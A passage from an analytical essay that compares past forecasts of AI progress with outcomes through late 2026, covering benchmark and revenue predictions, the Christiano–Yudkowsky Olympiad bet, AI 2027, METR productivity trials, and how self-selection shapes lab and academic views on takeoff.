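| Time horizon at an 80% success rate | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

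Todd made his own FrontierMath and programming forecasts in August 2025 as part of the LEAP panel, where he was more optimistic than most members. Although the AI Digest survey had taken place several months earlier, its respondents expected a higher FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 than Todd expected by the end of 2026. The comparison is unusually useful because both exercises asked about the same benchmark. The AI Digest respondents, who were self-selected readers expecting fast progress, were almost exactly right, while the broader panel of experts underestimated progress.

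He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated percentage points on a benchmark as equal steps, although going from 2 to 4 percent may take about as much progress as going from 10 to 20.

One common way to correct for this is to extrapolate the odds of solving a problem, p/(1 − p), instead of the percentage p. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2 percent at the end of 2024 to 40.7 percent a year later, which multiplied the odds by about 34. Nine more months of the same growth would have brought the score to about 90 percent in September 2026, close to the actual 94. This method can work very well, but the result depends on which trend forecasters extend. If they start from o3's 24 percent instead, the odds only doubled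 in 2025, and the same method gives 55 percent.

Todd's rule is that what company leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Claude was writing that share of Anthropic's own code by September 2026, 18 months later, and may have reached it some months earlier. The leaders' forecasts were late, but not by much compared with the researchers' 28-year error about mathematics. However, Todd is summarizing public remarks, which rarely include probabilities, and he chose which ones to count. Company leaders can also speed up or delay some of the events they predict.

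Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment. This fits many skeptics' view that the wider economy changes much more slowly than benchmark scores. However, AI revenue has grown faster than almost anyone predicted.

Superforecasters could still prove closer than experts on particular questions. LEAP's median expert expected 80 percent success on eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. If Todd's forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 proves right, eight hours would be less than half a doubling away and could come in early 2027, so both groups' forecasts would have been too late, with the experts further off.

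But an early date doesn't always reflect confidence in AI. In another LEAP question, superforecasters predicted that AI would beat their own record on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, in 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that many superforecasters thought this would mean little, because the human record dates from a single exercise in 2024 and developers keep entering new AI systems, so one may eventually pass it by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a reason to play down the milestone, but these concerns come from the respondents' written explanations.

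### A forecast revised too far?

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the best AI models would have a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave an 80 percent chance that it would be under about 40 hours. The best published figure was then about five hours. The next month, METR estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she had been much too conservative, and guessed that the time horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year.

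In November, METR measured time horizons of up to 27 hours on its newer and harder tasks. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, that would reach about 35 hours by the end of December. Her January forecast now looks better than the correction, although the two sets of tasks differ too much for a clean comparison. The estimate that changed her mind was also very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

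Other forecasts have been hard to resolve. In January, Cotra also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. After a wave of new theorems that summer, she decided she had been wrong, but in *hurtling through 2026* (2026) she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

### The Olympiad bet

In 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky settled on AI performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a rare near-term question on which they differed. According to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the contest would perform well enough for a gold medal, under the contest's time limits, at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave a 16 percent chance. Christiano also gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, chosen by a fixed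 rule.

The bet grew out of a challenge that required developers to publish the AI's code before the Olympiad began. Yudkowsky objected that this requirement could make the prediction fail even if an AI had the ability, and the final test left it out. The prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* set out the criterion for conceding, which was a credible public announcement that an AI built before July 15, 2025 had fully solved enough of that year's problems. OpenAI and Google both announced gold-level results that month. The market resolved to "yes", and according to a comment under Christiano's post, he confirmed the result, so Yudkowsky won under the agreed terms.

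Yudkowsky won by a factor of two, because he had given AI a 16 percent chance of winning the medal and Christiano had given it 8 percent. Christiano called this one "bit" of credit. If AI had failed, Christiano would have won by a factor of only 92/84, or about 1.1. Christiano's forecast was close to the 8.6 percent from experts in the 2022 tournament, and Yudkowsky's was the highest of the four forecasts. Some traders came closer than either theorist, and one reported bidding the new market down from 58 percent to 40.

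In the comments on the bet, one person guessed that most people working in deep learning would have given a figure above 16 percent. Christiano found this plausible, but guessed that most AI academics would have sided with him. Nobody polled either group, but the split they imagined resembles one that Field and colleagues found in 2025 between frontier-lab researchers and academics.

Christiano wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. He also argued that a surprise in automated theorem proving would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in fields where many companies compete, because theorem proving had received little investment and had no clear trend to extrapolate.

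His expectations for those fields have held up fairly well, since investment and revenue have both climbed steeply. He also expected the whole economy to grow faster, which has not happened yet.

### AI 2027 and its authors' model

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might come to automate its own development. Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts he reviewed and reports that events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. Its revenue forecast was too low. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

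The year in the title, 2027, was the authors' single most likely year for AGI, according to a note they added later. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, were somewhat later. A median can be later than the most likely year because AGI could arrive many years after that year but only a few years before it.

According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's own median moved from 2027 to 2028 between summer 2024 and the scenario's publication in April 2025. It then moved to the end of 2029 by that August and to 2030 by November, which brought him closer to the skeptics. He had moved back by November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which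 a company would rather keep its automated researchers than employ the world's best human ones without any AI.

METR's assessment of Anthropic was the largest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues inferred from it that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, they had forecast with a mathematical model how automation would speed up research. In that model, an acceleration that large by November had a probability below 4 percent, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the group.

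The people best known for predicting an intelligence explosion wrote a scenario in which events generally moved somewhat faster than they did in reality. If METR is right, their later model nonetheless underestimated how strong the feedback loop at the center of their argument already was. They have several possible explanations for the model's failure but have reached no firm conclusion.

Other people who study the question closely also expected too little acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. However, comparing these forecasts with what happened depends on METR's estimate of how much of the acceleration came from AI, which is contested.

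Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster began with an August 2021 essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*. He reviewed its predictions in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. More than a year before ChatGPT, he described chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering and groups of models that check one another's work. Reasoning models and AI agents now do both. He expected 2026 to be the year of the AI assistant, and he expected AI to have had no effect on GDP by then. He also predicted American restrictions on chip sales to China, though he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022.

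Kokotajlo was wrong about several other things. He expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 and overestimated how quickly companies would build new chip factories, the kind of error hardware engineers accuse theorists of making. He also predicted that a flood of AI propaganda would lead American political groups to use separate technology, and he expected developers to create agents by training language models on games. He says he was partly lucky to get so many of the years right, and that his chip predictions were too vague to judge precisely.

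### Forecasts that came too soon

Theorists have a longer record of expecting too much too early. Around 2001, Yudkowsky expected the small institute he had helped found to build a superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, but it never did. That forecast was much further off than his Olympiad estimate, and it assumed that a handful of people with the right ideas could build such an AI.

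In 2008, Yudkowsky still thought that a small project might leap ahead of everyone else. He gave no date, so nobody can say the prediction has failed, but progress since then has looked more like what Robin Hanson described. The leading models have come from companies that spend billions of dollars, and the best two or three developers have usually stayed within months of one another. Yudkowsky could reply that the jump he had in mind comes after AI can improve itself without help, which has not happened.

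People who built AI systems made the same kind of error, and the anonymously compiled *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026) lists several examples. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon thought machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years, and in 1970 Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Experience building AI does not seem to make forecasts consistently too early or too late, since these pioneers were decades too early about general AI and the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2024 were decades too late about mathematics.

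### Who was too slow and who was too fast

The table covers forecasts that people can already compare with events, including a few whose deadlines have not quite passed.

| Forecasters | Too slow | Close | Too fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Benchmarks, the Olympiad, AI revenue | | Green hydrogen, carbon capture |
| Experts in the 2022 tournament | Benchmarks and the Olympiad, by less | | Green hydrogen and carbon capture, by more |
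| Researchers in the AI Impacts surveys | Essays, open mathematics problems | | Folding laundry |
| AI Digest respondents | Cybersecurity, computer use, revenue | RE-Bench, FrontierMath | Software bugs, public concern |
| Todd | FrontierMath, contest programming, open mathematics problems | Time horizon | Possibly revenue |
| Company leaders | | | Capabilities, by up to about a year |
| Cotra | | Time horizon (January forecast) | Time horizon (March revision) |
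| Christiano | The Olympiad | Rising investment and revenue | |
| Yudkowsky | The Olympiad, by less | | Superhuman AI by about 2010 |
| Kokotajlo and his co-authors | Revenue, acceleration caused by AI | Assistants and agents | Overall pace, chip factories |
| Dettmers | Size of chip clusters, performance per dollar | Limits of low-precision arithmetic | |
| Simon, Newell and Minsky | | | Chess, human-level AI |

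Many of the entries under "too slow" date from 2021 or later, while the early forecasts of human-level or superhuman AI are mostly under "too fast". The theorists' record therefore looks good over the last five years alone, but the record since 1958 gives reason to doubt everyone's forecasts.

### Why this does not rank the groups on takeoff

Rapid improvement in language models lay behind the results of all four AI questions in the tournament, so they aren't independent evidence that the experts forecast better. Multiplying the experts' advantages, which range from 2.2 to 3.7 times, would therefore overstate their lead, at about 65 times. If the four questions really amount to one, the lead is only two- to fourfold. The same problem affects the forecasts Todd compared, since stronger models raise mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue together. A forecaster who was generally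 optimistic about AI after 2024 would therefore have looked good on nearly every question.

Fame also distorts the record. Thousands of people have written about the future of AI, and some of them were bound to describe 2026 fairly well. Journalists interview those people and forget the others, so a famous correct forecast is weaker evidence of skill than it appears. An archive of wrong predictions has the opposite bias because its compilers leave out the correct ones. The tournament and the AI Digest survey avoid much of this problem because the organizers collected all participants' answers beforehand, although people still chose whether to take part.

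The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether participants' short-run accuracy was correlated with their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI. All the correlations were close to zero. So even in the one exercise with a large set of resolved questions, accuracy gave no reason to prefer one side's view of the more distant future. The next large batch of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and the experts gave it 9 percent.

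A forecast of speed can also be accurate when the theory behind it is wrong, or when there is no theory. Someone who extended the right trend line on a chart of time horizons would have done well without any view about whether AI was speeding up its own development. Because chip supplies have grown rapidly throughout the period, a skeptic could have greatly underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise and still be right that a shortage of chips for experiments will limit automated research. A theorist could have predicted 2026 accurately and still be wrong about how the returns to research behave after full automation.

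A direct test of takeoff would need forecasts of what happens once AI does most AI research. Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to write such a test as a bet. Christiano suggested that Yudkowsky could claim victory if the world economy grew by 50 percent in one year after growing by less than 10 percent the year before, because that would leave no time for the slower doubling of the economy that Christiano expected first. He admitted the terms were unsatisfying, since the bet might pay out only when the world was about to change beyond recognition.

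Kokotajlo and Erdil have since given probabilities for an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026) reports that in November Erdil put the chance at around 20 percent, while Kokotajlo put it above 50. Erdil, who led the study of returns to research in chess programming, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. If the explosion happens before 2029, Kokotajlo will have given the actual outcome at least 2.5 times the probability Erdil did, and if it doesn't, Erdil will have given the actual outcome at least 1.6 times the probability Kokotajlo did.

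## Whether building AI systems helps people predict them

Machine-learning engineers, hardware engineers and AI safety theorists may disagree about how fast AI capability can jump because they know different things. A frontier-lab researcher knows how the next model performs, a hardware engineer knows how long it takes to build a factory, and a theorist may have studied feedback loops for years. If one kind of knowledge made people better at judging how fast capability can jump, everyone else would have good reason to defer to those who have it.

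### When experience improves judgment

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein began with opposite views of expert intuition. Kahneman had studied confident experts who were wrong, and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions within seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust when the same signs usually come before the same outcomes and the person has practiced for a long time with quick, clear feedback. Nurses who care for premature babies meet both conditions, and some can recognize an infection before a blood test detects it. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters don't meet both conditions. Kahneman and Klein warned that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, because people can feel just as sure when the signs are unreliable.

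They also pointed out that professionals often have skill at some of their tasks and little at others, and may not notice the difference. An engineer who guesses whether a training run will fail makes many such guesses a year and learns the result within days, while someone who forecasts the next model's benchmark scores waits months. That may still be enough feedback to learn from, and AI experts did forecast benchmarks better than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. But nobody has had feedback on forecasts of what happens after AI takes over AI research, so no group can have learned to make them well.

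In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. They reported that experts' predictions contradicted one another and looked just like those of non-experts. In both groups, the most common prediction was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away.

Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged that their comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake after Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed in 2016 that the published data did not record who was an expert. The column they had used recorded how people arrived at their predictions, and one of its categories, "expert authority", could include a non-expert who cited an expert. The data still show that the predictions varied widely and that many failed, but they can't show whether expertise helped. The predictions were also about when AI would arrive,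 not how fast it would improve afterwards.

### A trial with experienced programmers

Forecasts about AI research depend partly on how much AI already speeds people up. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial for METR that tested how well the people doing the work can judge this. The participants were 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects were mature and averaged more than a million lines of code.

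Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the programmer could use AI for that task. The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly worked in the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models available. They recorded their screens and reported their working time.

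The table converts the results into minutes for a task that would take an hour without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 37 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 37 |
| Programmers' forecast | 46 |
| Programmers' estimate after the trial | 48 |
| Measured result | 71 |

Tasks took the programmers 19 percent longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20 percent, so months of experience with the tools had hardly changed their opinion.

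The same programmers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longest. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. Kahneman and Klein described this kind of uneven skill. Programmers find out how long each task took, but they never find out how long a task they did with AI would have taken without it, or the reverse.

The machine-learning experts came from frontier labs and leading universities. They had read a detailed description of the trial and could earn money for accuracy, yet their predictions were about as far off as the economists' and further off than the programmers'. Knowing how AI models work did not help them predict how the models would affect a programmer's work. The average combines lab staff and academics, so it doesn't show whether one group did better than the other.

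The slowdown may not apply to other kinds of work. Becker and colleagues found evidence that AI helped less because the programmers knew their code well and the projects were large. The programmers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and spent 9 percent of their time checking and cleaning up its output. AI might have saved time on a small new project or in unfamiliar code.

### Later measurements

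The tools have improved greatly since then. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI had reduced working time by 18 percent for the returning programmers and 4 percent for the new ones, though both confidence intervals included zero.

METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. More programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it harder to recruit people who disliked working without AI. Some participants ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken.

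Another method doesn't require anyone to work without AI. Also in February, METR (2026) published an analysis of 5,305 sessions in which seven of its staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work, and METR divided this by the time the staff had spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. Epoch AI later applied the method to 7,524 changes in the public code of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. It found that contributors sometimes produced more in a day than an experienced developer could in 24 hours of work without AI, and that such days were becoming more common.

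METR treats its ratios as a soft upper limit on the productivity gain, because people use AI mostly where it helps and sometimes for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. Someone who works four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings is only 2.5 times as productive overall. The METR staff who estimated their own time savings gave lower figures than the AI model did, the opposite of what happened in the 2025 trial. They knew about that trial, which may have made them more careful or too cautious. The AI model may also have exaggerated the savings, since it usually gave longer times than people did when METR checked it.

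In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. A researcher might build a dashboard ten times as fast with AI but gain little because the project hardly needed one. Respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the programmers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI. The survey respondents and the programmers were different people doing different work, so this doesn't prove that the respondents' memories were wrong.

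METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

### How much faster lab staff think they have become

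Estimates of how much AI has helped Anthropic's staff vary widely.

| When | Basis of the estimate | Gain in productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Survey of 132 Anthropic engineers | 1.5 times |
| Spring 2026 | Anthropic's poll of its technical staff | About 4 times |
| Spring 2026 | Redwood Research's guess | About 1.55 times |
| July 2026 | METR researcher's calculation from code output | About 2.5 times |
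| November 2026 | Cotra's calculation from the pace of progress | About 10 times |
| November 2026 | Informal reports from Anthropic's staff | About 12 times |

The technology publisher O'Reilly reported the late 2025 figure. The fourfold figure comes from the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic took the figure seriously but estimated that AI had less than doubled the company's overall pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas.

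Some of the differences come from what people mean by a gain. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, distinguishes several meanings. A fourfold gain could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, even though nobody would have done some of that work by hand. Redwood prefers to ask how much faster everyone would have to work, in meetings as well as in coding, to make up for losing AI. It guessed about 1.55 times as fast, and thought well-informed Anthropic employees would put the figure nearer 1.5 than 4.

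Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated the increase in Anthropic's research output from the amount of code its staff produced rather than from their impressions. The company reported that each contributor was producing eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and is as important as the rest of the work, eight times the code multiplies research output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa lowered this to about 2.5 because some of the extra code has little value. METR published the calculation with a note that others on its staff disagreed.

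In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) also criticized the company's staff survey, concluding that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Theorists nonetheless rely on such self-reports. Lifland and colleagues extended the trend in self-reported gains and projected that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in mid-2028, but warned that the self-reports may be too optimistic.

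Anthropic and Redwood Research also disagree about how a gain in researchers' productivity affects AI progress. If L is the gain, Redwood Research's formula for the pace of progress is

(2/3) × L^0.55 + 1/3

Under Redwood Research's formula, the pace of AI progress doubles when staff become about 5.3 times as productive. Anthropic estimated in the system card that doubling the pace would take a productivity multiplier of about 40, roughly ten times what its staff had reported. Staff now informally report being 12 times as productive. If that is right and Anthropic's estimate follows a simple power law, AI progress should have been about 1.6 times as fast, close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's assessment. Redwood's formula gives nearly 3 for the same productivity, and gives 1.7 when staff are only about 3.7 times as productive.

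Extra labor adds fairly little to progress if staff are right about how much faster they work, but a lot if they are exaggerating. Skeptics say that computing power will limit an intelligence explosion. A reliable measure of uplift would help test this claim, but the staff's own impressions can't settle it.

### What insiders can see

Lab staff have some information that outsiders lack. Anthropic reported in an April 2026 system card that its models had started improving faster, at an estimated 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on the starting point. METR's outside assessment appeared seven months later. Lab staff also see failed experiments, which outsiders rarely hear about.

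People who build AI systems may also remember objections that turned out to be wrong. Someone who has trained language models since 2020 has heard that the models would never do reliable arithmetic, write useful programs or solve competition mathematics. Models have since overcome each of these limits, which gives that person a reason to doubt the next objection. But the record is short, the remaining obstacles may differ from the earlier ones, and people may remember failed objections better than correct ones.

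People with private information about an AI system can still misinterpret it. In the first weeks that Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview, some reported that it had made major research contributions by itself. When the company checked, the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. In some cases the model had carried out a person's idea. Anthropic could correct these impressions because it had the full record, so inside knowledge did help, but only after someone had checked it.

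*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research a lot, though by less than a factor of two. In its private report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

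The people who saw the private data did not all draw the same conclusion either. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. An obstacle could still appear later, when AI does far more of the research.

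### Why daily work can make a breakthrough feel remote

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that even leading scientists often think a technology is decades away shortly before it arrives. One of his examples was the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction in uranium at about 10 percent and three years later oversaw the first one. Another was Wilbur Wright, who said in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, two years before he and his brother did.

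Yudkowsky argued that people judge how far away a technology is by how hard it would be to build with the tools they have. AI researchers spend their days struggling to get systems to work, so the idea of a machine as capable as a person can seem absurd to them. But whoever builds that machine will have better tools, and the work may feel just as difficult until shortly before it succeeds.

He also described asking a panel of AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one suggested scoring 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can tell what a pronoun refers to. Performance improved unexpectedly within months, though not to 80 percent. Models passed 90 percent in 2019, shortly after the two-year period had ended, so the prediction held.

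The historical examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because Yudkowsky chose cases in which experts were too pessimistic. Leo Szilard, another physicist, thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and took the possibility seriously long before Fermi did. Experts can also be far too optimistic. In 1955 the nuclear physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion energy within two decades, but until 2022 no laboratory had got more energy out of a fusion target than its lasers delivered to it. Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason not to treat the feeling that AI is far away as evidence that it is. But the argument gives no reason to think AI is close, and it gives little evidence about how fast AI would improve after it arrived.

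His explanation suggests that people who work with AI would underestimate it, but METR's programmers overestimated how much it helped them. Both errors are possible, because struggling with a model can make future AI seem remote, while watching it write a page of code in seconds can make today's AI seem more useful than it is. The programmers' error is a particular problem for estimates of how much AI speeds up research, because those often start with how much faster researchers feel they are working.

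### Who has direct evidence

Speed depends on several things, and no group has direct evidence on all of them.

| Part of the question | Who has direct evidence | How soon they learn whether they were right | Main gap in their knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trends in model capability | Frontier-lab staff, and later anyone who tests released models | Months | Whether benchmark gains carry over to research |
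| Cost and length of experiments | Frontier-lab researchers for large runs, academics for small ones | Hours to months | How much better AI could plan experiments |
| Supply of chips | Hardware engineers, data-center builders and large buyers | Months to years | How much software will need |
| Returns to research | Nobody directly, though labs have the best data on staff and computing | Years | What happens when AI does most of the work |
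| Behavior of systems not yet built | Nobody | No feedback yet | Almost everything |

Practitioners have most of the direct evidence in the first three rows. Theorists and economists contribute mainly to the fourth, by building models and working out what the available data imply. The last row matters most to the dispute about an explosion, but no one has experience of it from their work.

### What people with the same training disagree about

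In the interviews by Field and colleagues, frontier-lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academic researchers were more divided. Training in machine learning can't explain that difference, because both groups study the same mathematics, read the same papers and often come from the same doctoral programs.

What people learn by building AI systems might help them predict those systems. Lab staff see unreleased models and large experiments, while many academics work with small budgets and older systems. Many of the people interviewed expected labs to keep their strongest research models to themselves, which could widen this information gap.

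METR's assessment of Anthropic is the closest thing to a test of this explanation. The METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, but eleven weeks with the company's data moved most of them toward the view common at the labs. But Tom Davidson, who saw only the public version, changed his mind more about automation than about whether an explosion would follow.

The 2025 pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute gave a similar result with different groups, though it had only 18 participants. When experts and superforecasters both assumed that AI had a given set of research abilities, almost all of their disagreement about a threefold acceleration disappeared, but they still disagreed about the effects on the world.

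Differences in knowledge probably explain much of the gap between lab researchers and academics over how fast AI is improving now and how soon it could take over AI research. They explain much less of the disagreement about whether explosive growth would follow, because the labs have no direct evidence of what happens after full automation. Even the lab researchers who saw a clear path to automated research often doubted that growth would be explosive.

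The four former lab researchers in the interviews complicate this explanation. They had the same training as the current staff and had once had similar access, but their views were mixed. They may have missed the latest evidence, or people with doubts may be more likely to leave. Interviewing the academics again would help separate these possibilities, because they have now used models at least as capable as those the lab researchers were using in August 2025. If private information caused the split, the academics' views should have moved close to the lab researchers' views at that time. If they haven't, the difference probably has more to do with who chooses to work at a lab, or with what people there stand to gain.

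## Who joins each group and what its members stand to gain

Frontier-lab researchers could expect faster progress than academics because of who joins the labs or what lab staff stand to gain, even if working there had taught them nothing. Neither effect would make the labs' forecasts wrong. But if either is strong, agreement among lab staff is weaker evidence than it looks, and the same is true of agreement among academics or among theorists.

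### How sorting alone can create a gap

Suppose half of 1,000 machine-learning researchers expect a fast takeoff. The frontier labs hire 30 percent of these believers and 10 percent of the others, so they employ 150 believers and 50 others, and 75 percent of their researchers are believers. Among the 800 researchers who stay in academia, 350 are believers, or 44 percent. A survey would find a gap of 31 percentage points between the two groups due to hiring alone, without anyone having learned anything or changed their mind.

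The odds that a member of the group is a believer equal the odds that a candidate is one, multiplied by how many times as often believers join as non-believers. In the example, believers join three times as often, so odds of 1 to 1 become 3 to 1.

Departures can widen the gap between lab staff and academics. Suppose 75 percent of lab staff are believers, and a fifth of the believers and two-fifths of the others quit. Believers would then make up 80 percent of the remaining staff and 60 percent of those who left, and the share among former staff would fall between those of current staff and academics. Field and colleagues interviewed four former lab researchers, whose mixed views fit this pattern, but four people are too few to establish it. Lab participants in the same study said that "deep believers" often leave academia for the labs, so some sorting probably happens, though nobody has measured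 how much.

The effect should be stronger in safety organizations, because someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is impossible has little reason to spend a career studying it. If 10 percent of graduates expected a fast takeoff and were 50 times as likely as the rest to take such a job, they would make up about 85 percent of the staff. A theorist who decides the danger is small will probably also move to another subject. Broad agreement among theorists that an explosion is worth worrying about therefore provides little evidence beyond their arguments.

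The people who stay in academia include those the labs did not attract and those who want to publish freely or choose their own subject. Academics may be skeptical partly because believers have left for the labs. Hardware companies probably sort people less on this question, since designing a memory chip requires no opinion about takeoff. If half the potential recruits are believers and both groups join equally often, half the hires will be believers. A startup that makes chips only for AI may attract much the same people as a frontier lab, but there is no survey of either kind of hardware company.

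Self-selection can also favor people with good judgment. People who correctly expected in 2019 that larger language models would keep improving had a good reason to join OpenAI. Lab staff may therefore deserve some trust for opinions they already held when they joined, though being right about larger models doesn't show that they are right about what happens after AI takes over AI research.

The 2023 AI Impacts survey illustrates how hard it is to tell whether people's views come from studying a subject or led them to study it. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 9 percent chance of human extinction or a similar loss of power, while those who had thought little about it gave 5 percent. Grace and colleagues note that more thought should improve a prediction, but that people may also think more about a subject because it already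 worries them. Their paper also reports a much larger gap, in which 71 percent of the first group and 34 percent of the second gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 percent chance. The 71 percent figure can't be right if the first group's median for the same outcome was 5 percent, as the paper also reports.

### Who answers the surveys

People also choose whether to answer surveys, which can skew the results. If researchers who expect an intelligence explosion made up 20 percent of recipients but were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up 33 percent of respondents.

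Grace and colleagues sent their 2023 survey to 18,459 working email addresses, and 15 percent of recipients replied. They cite an analysis in which the median response rate was 26 percent, and surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10 percent. Their rate is respectable for such a long list, but most of the people invited did not reply.

The survey team tried to keep opinion from affecting who replied. It offered everyone $50 after finding in a small test that the reward led many more people to answer. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts reports that 95 percent of those who answered at least one question reached the end, which means few people quit in protest at questions about extinction. About 15 percent of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but most of them had probably not reached a page that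 mentioned extinction.

In the most convincing check, respondents who had discussed smarter-than-human machines a few times at most gave a median 5 percent chance of extinction or a similar disaster, the same as the whole sample. A rush of worried researchers can't explain that result, because people who have barely thought about a danger are unlikely to fill in a survey to draw attention to it.

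Some bias remains. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia replied at 84 percent of the average rate and expected HLMI sooner, so their lower response rate makes the survey's dates slightly too late. These checks are also more informative about the extinction questions than about the takeoff question, each version of which only about 300 people answered. The invitation list also leaves out lab engineers who don't publish.

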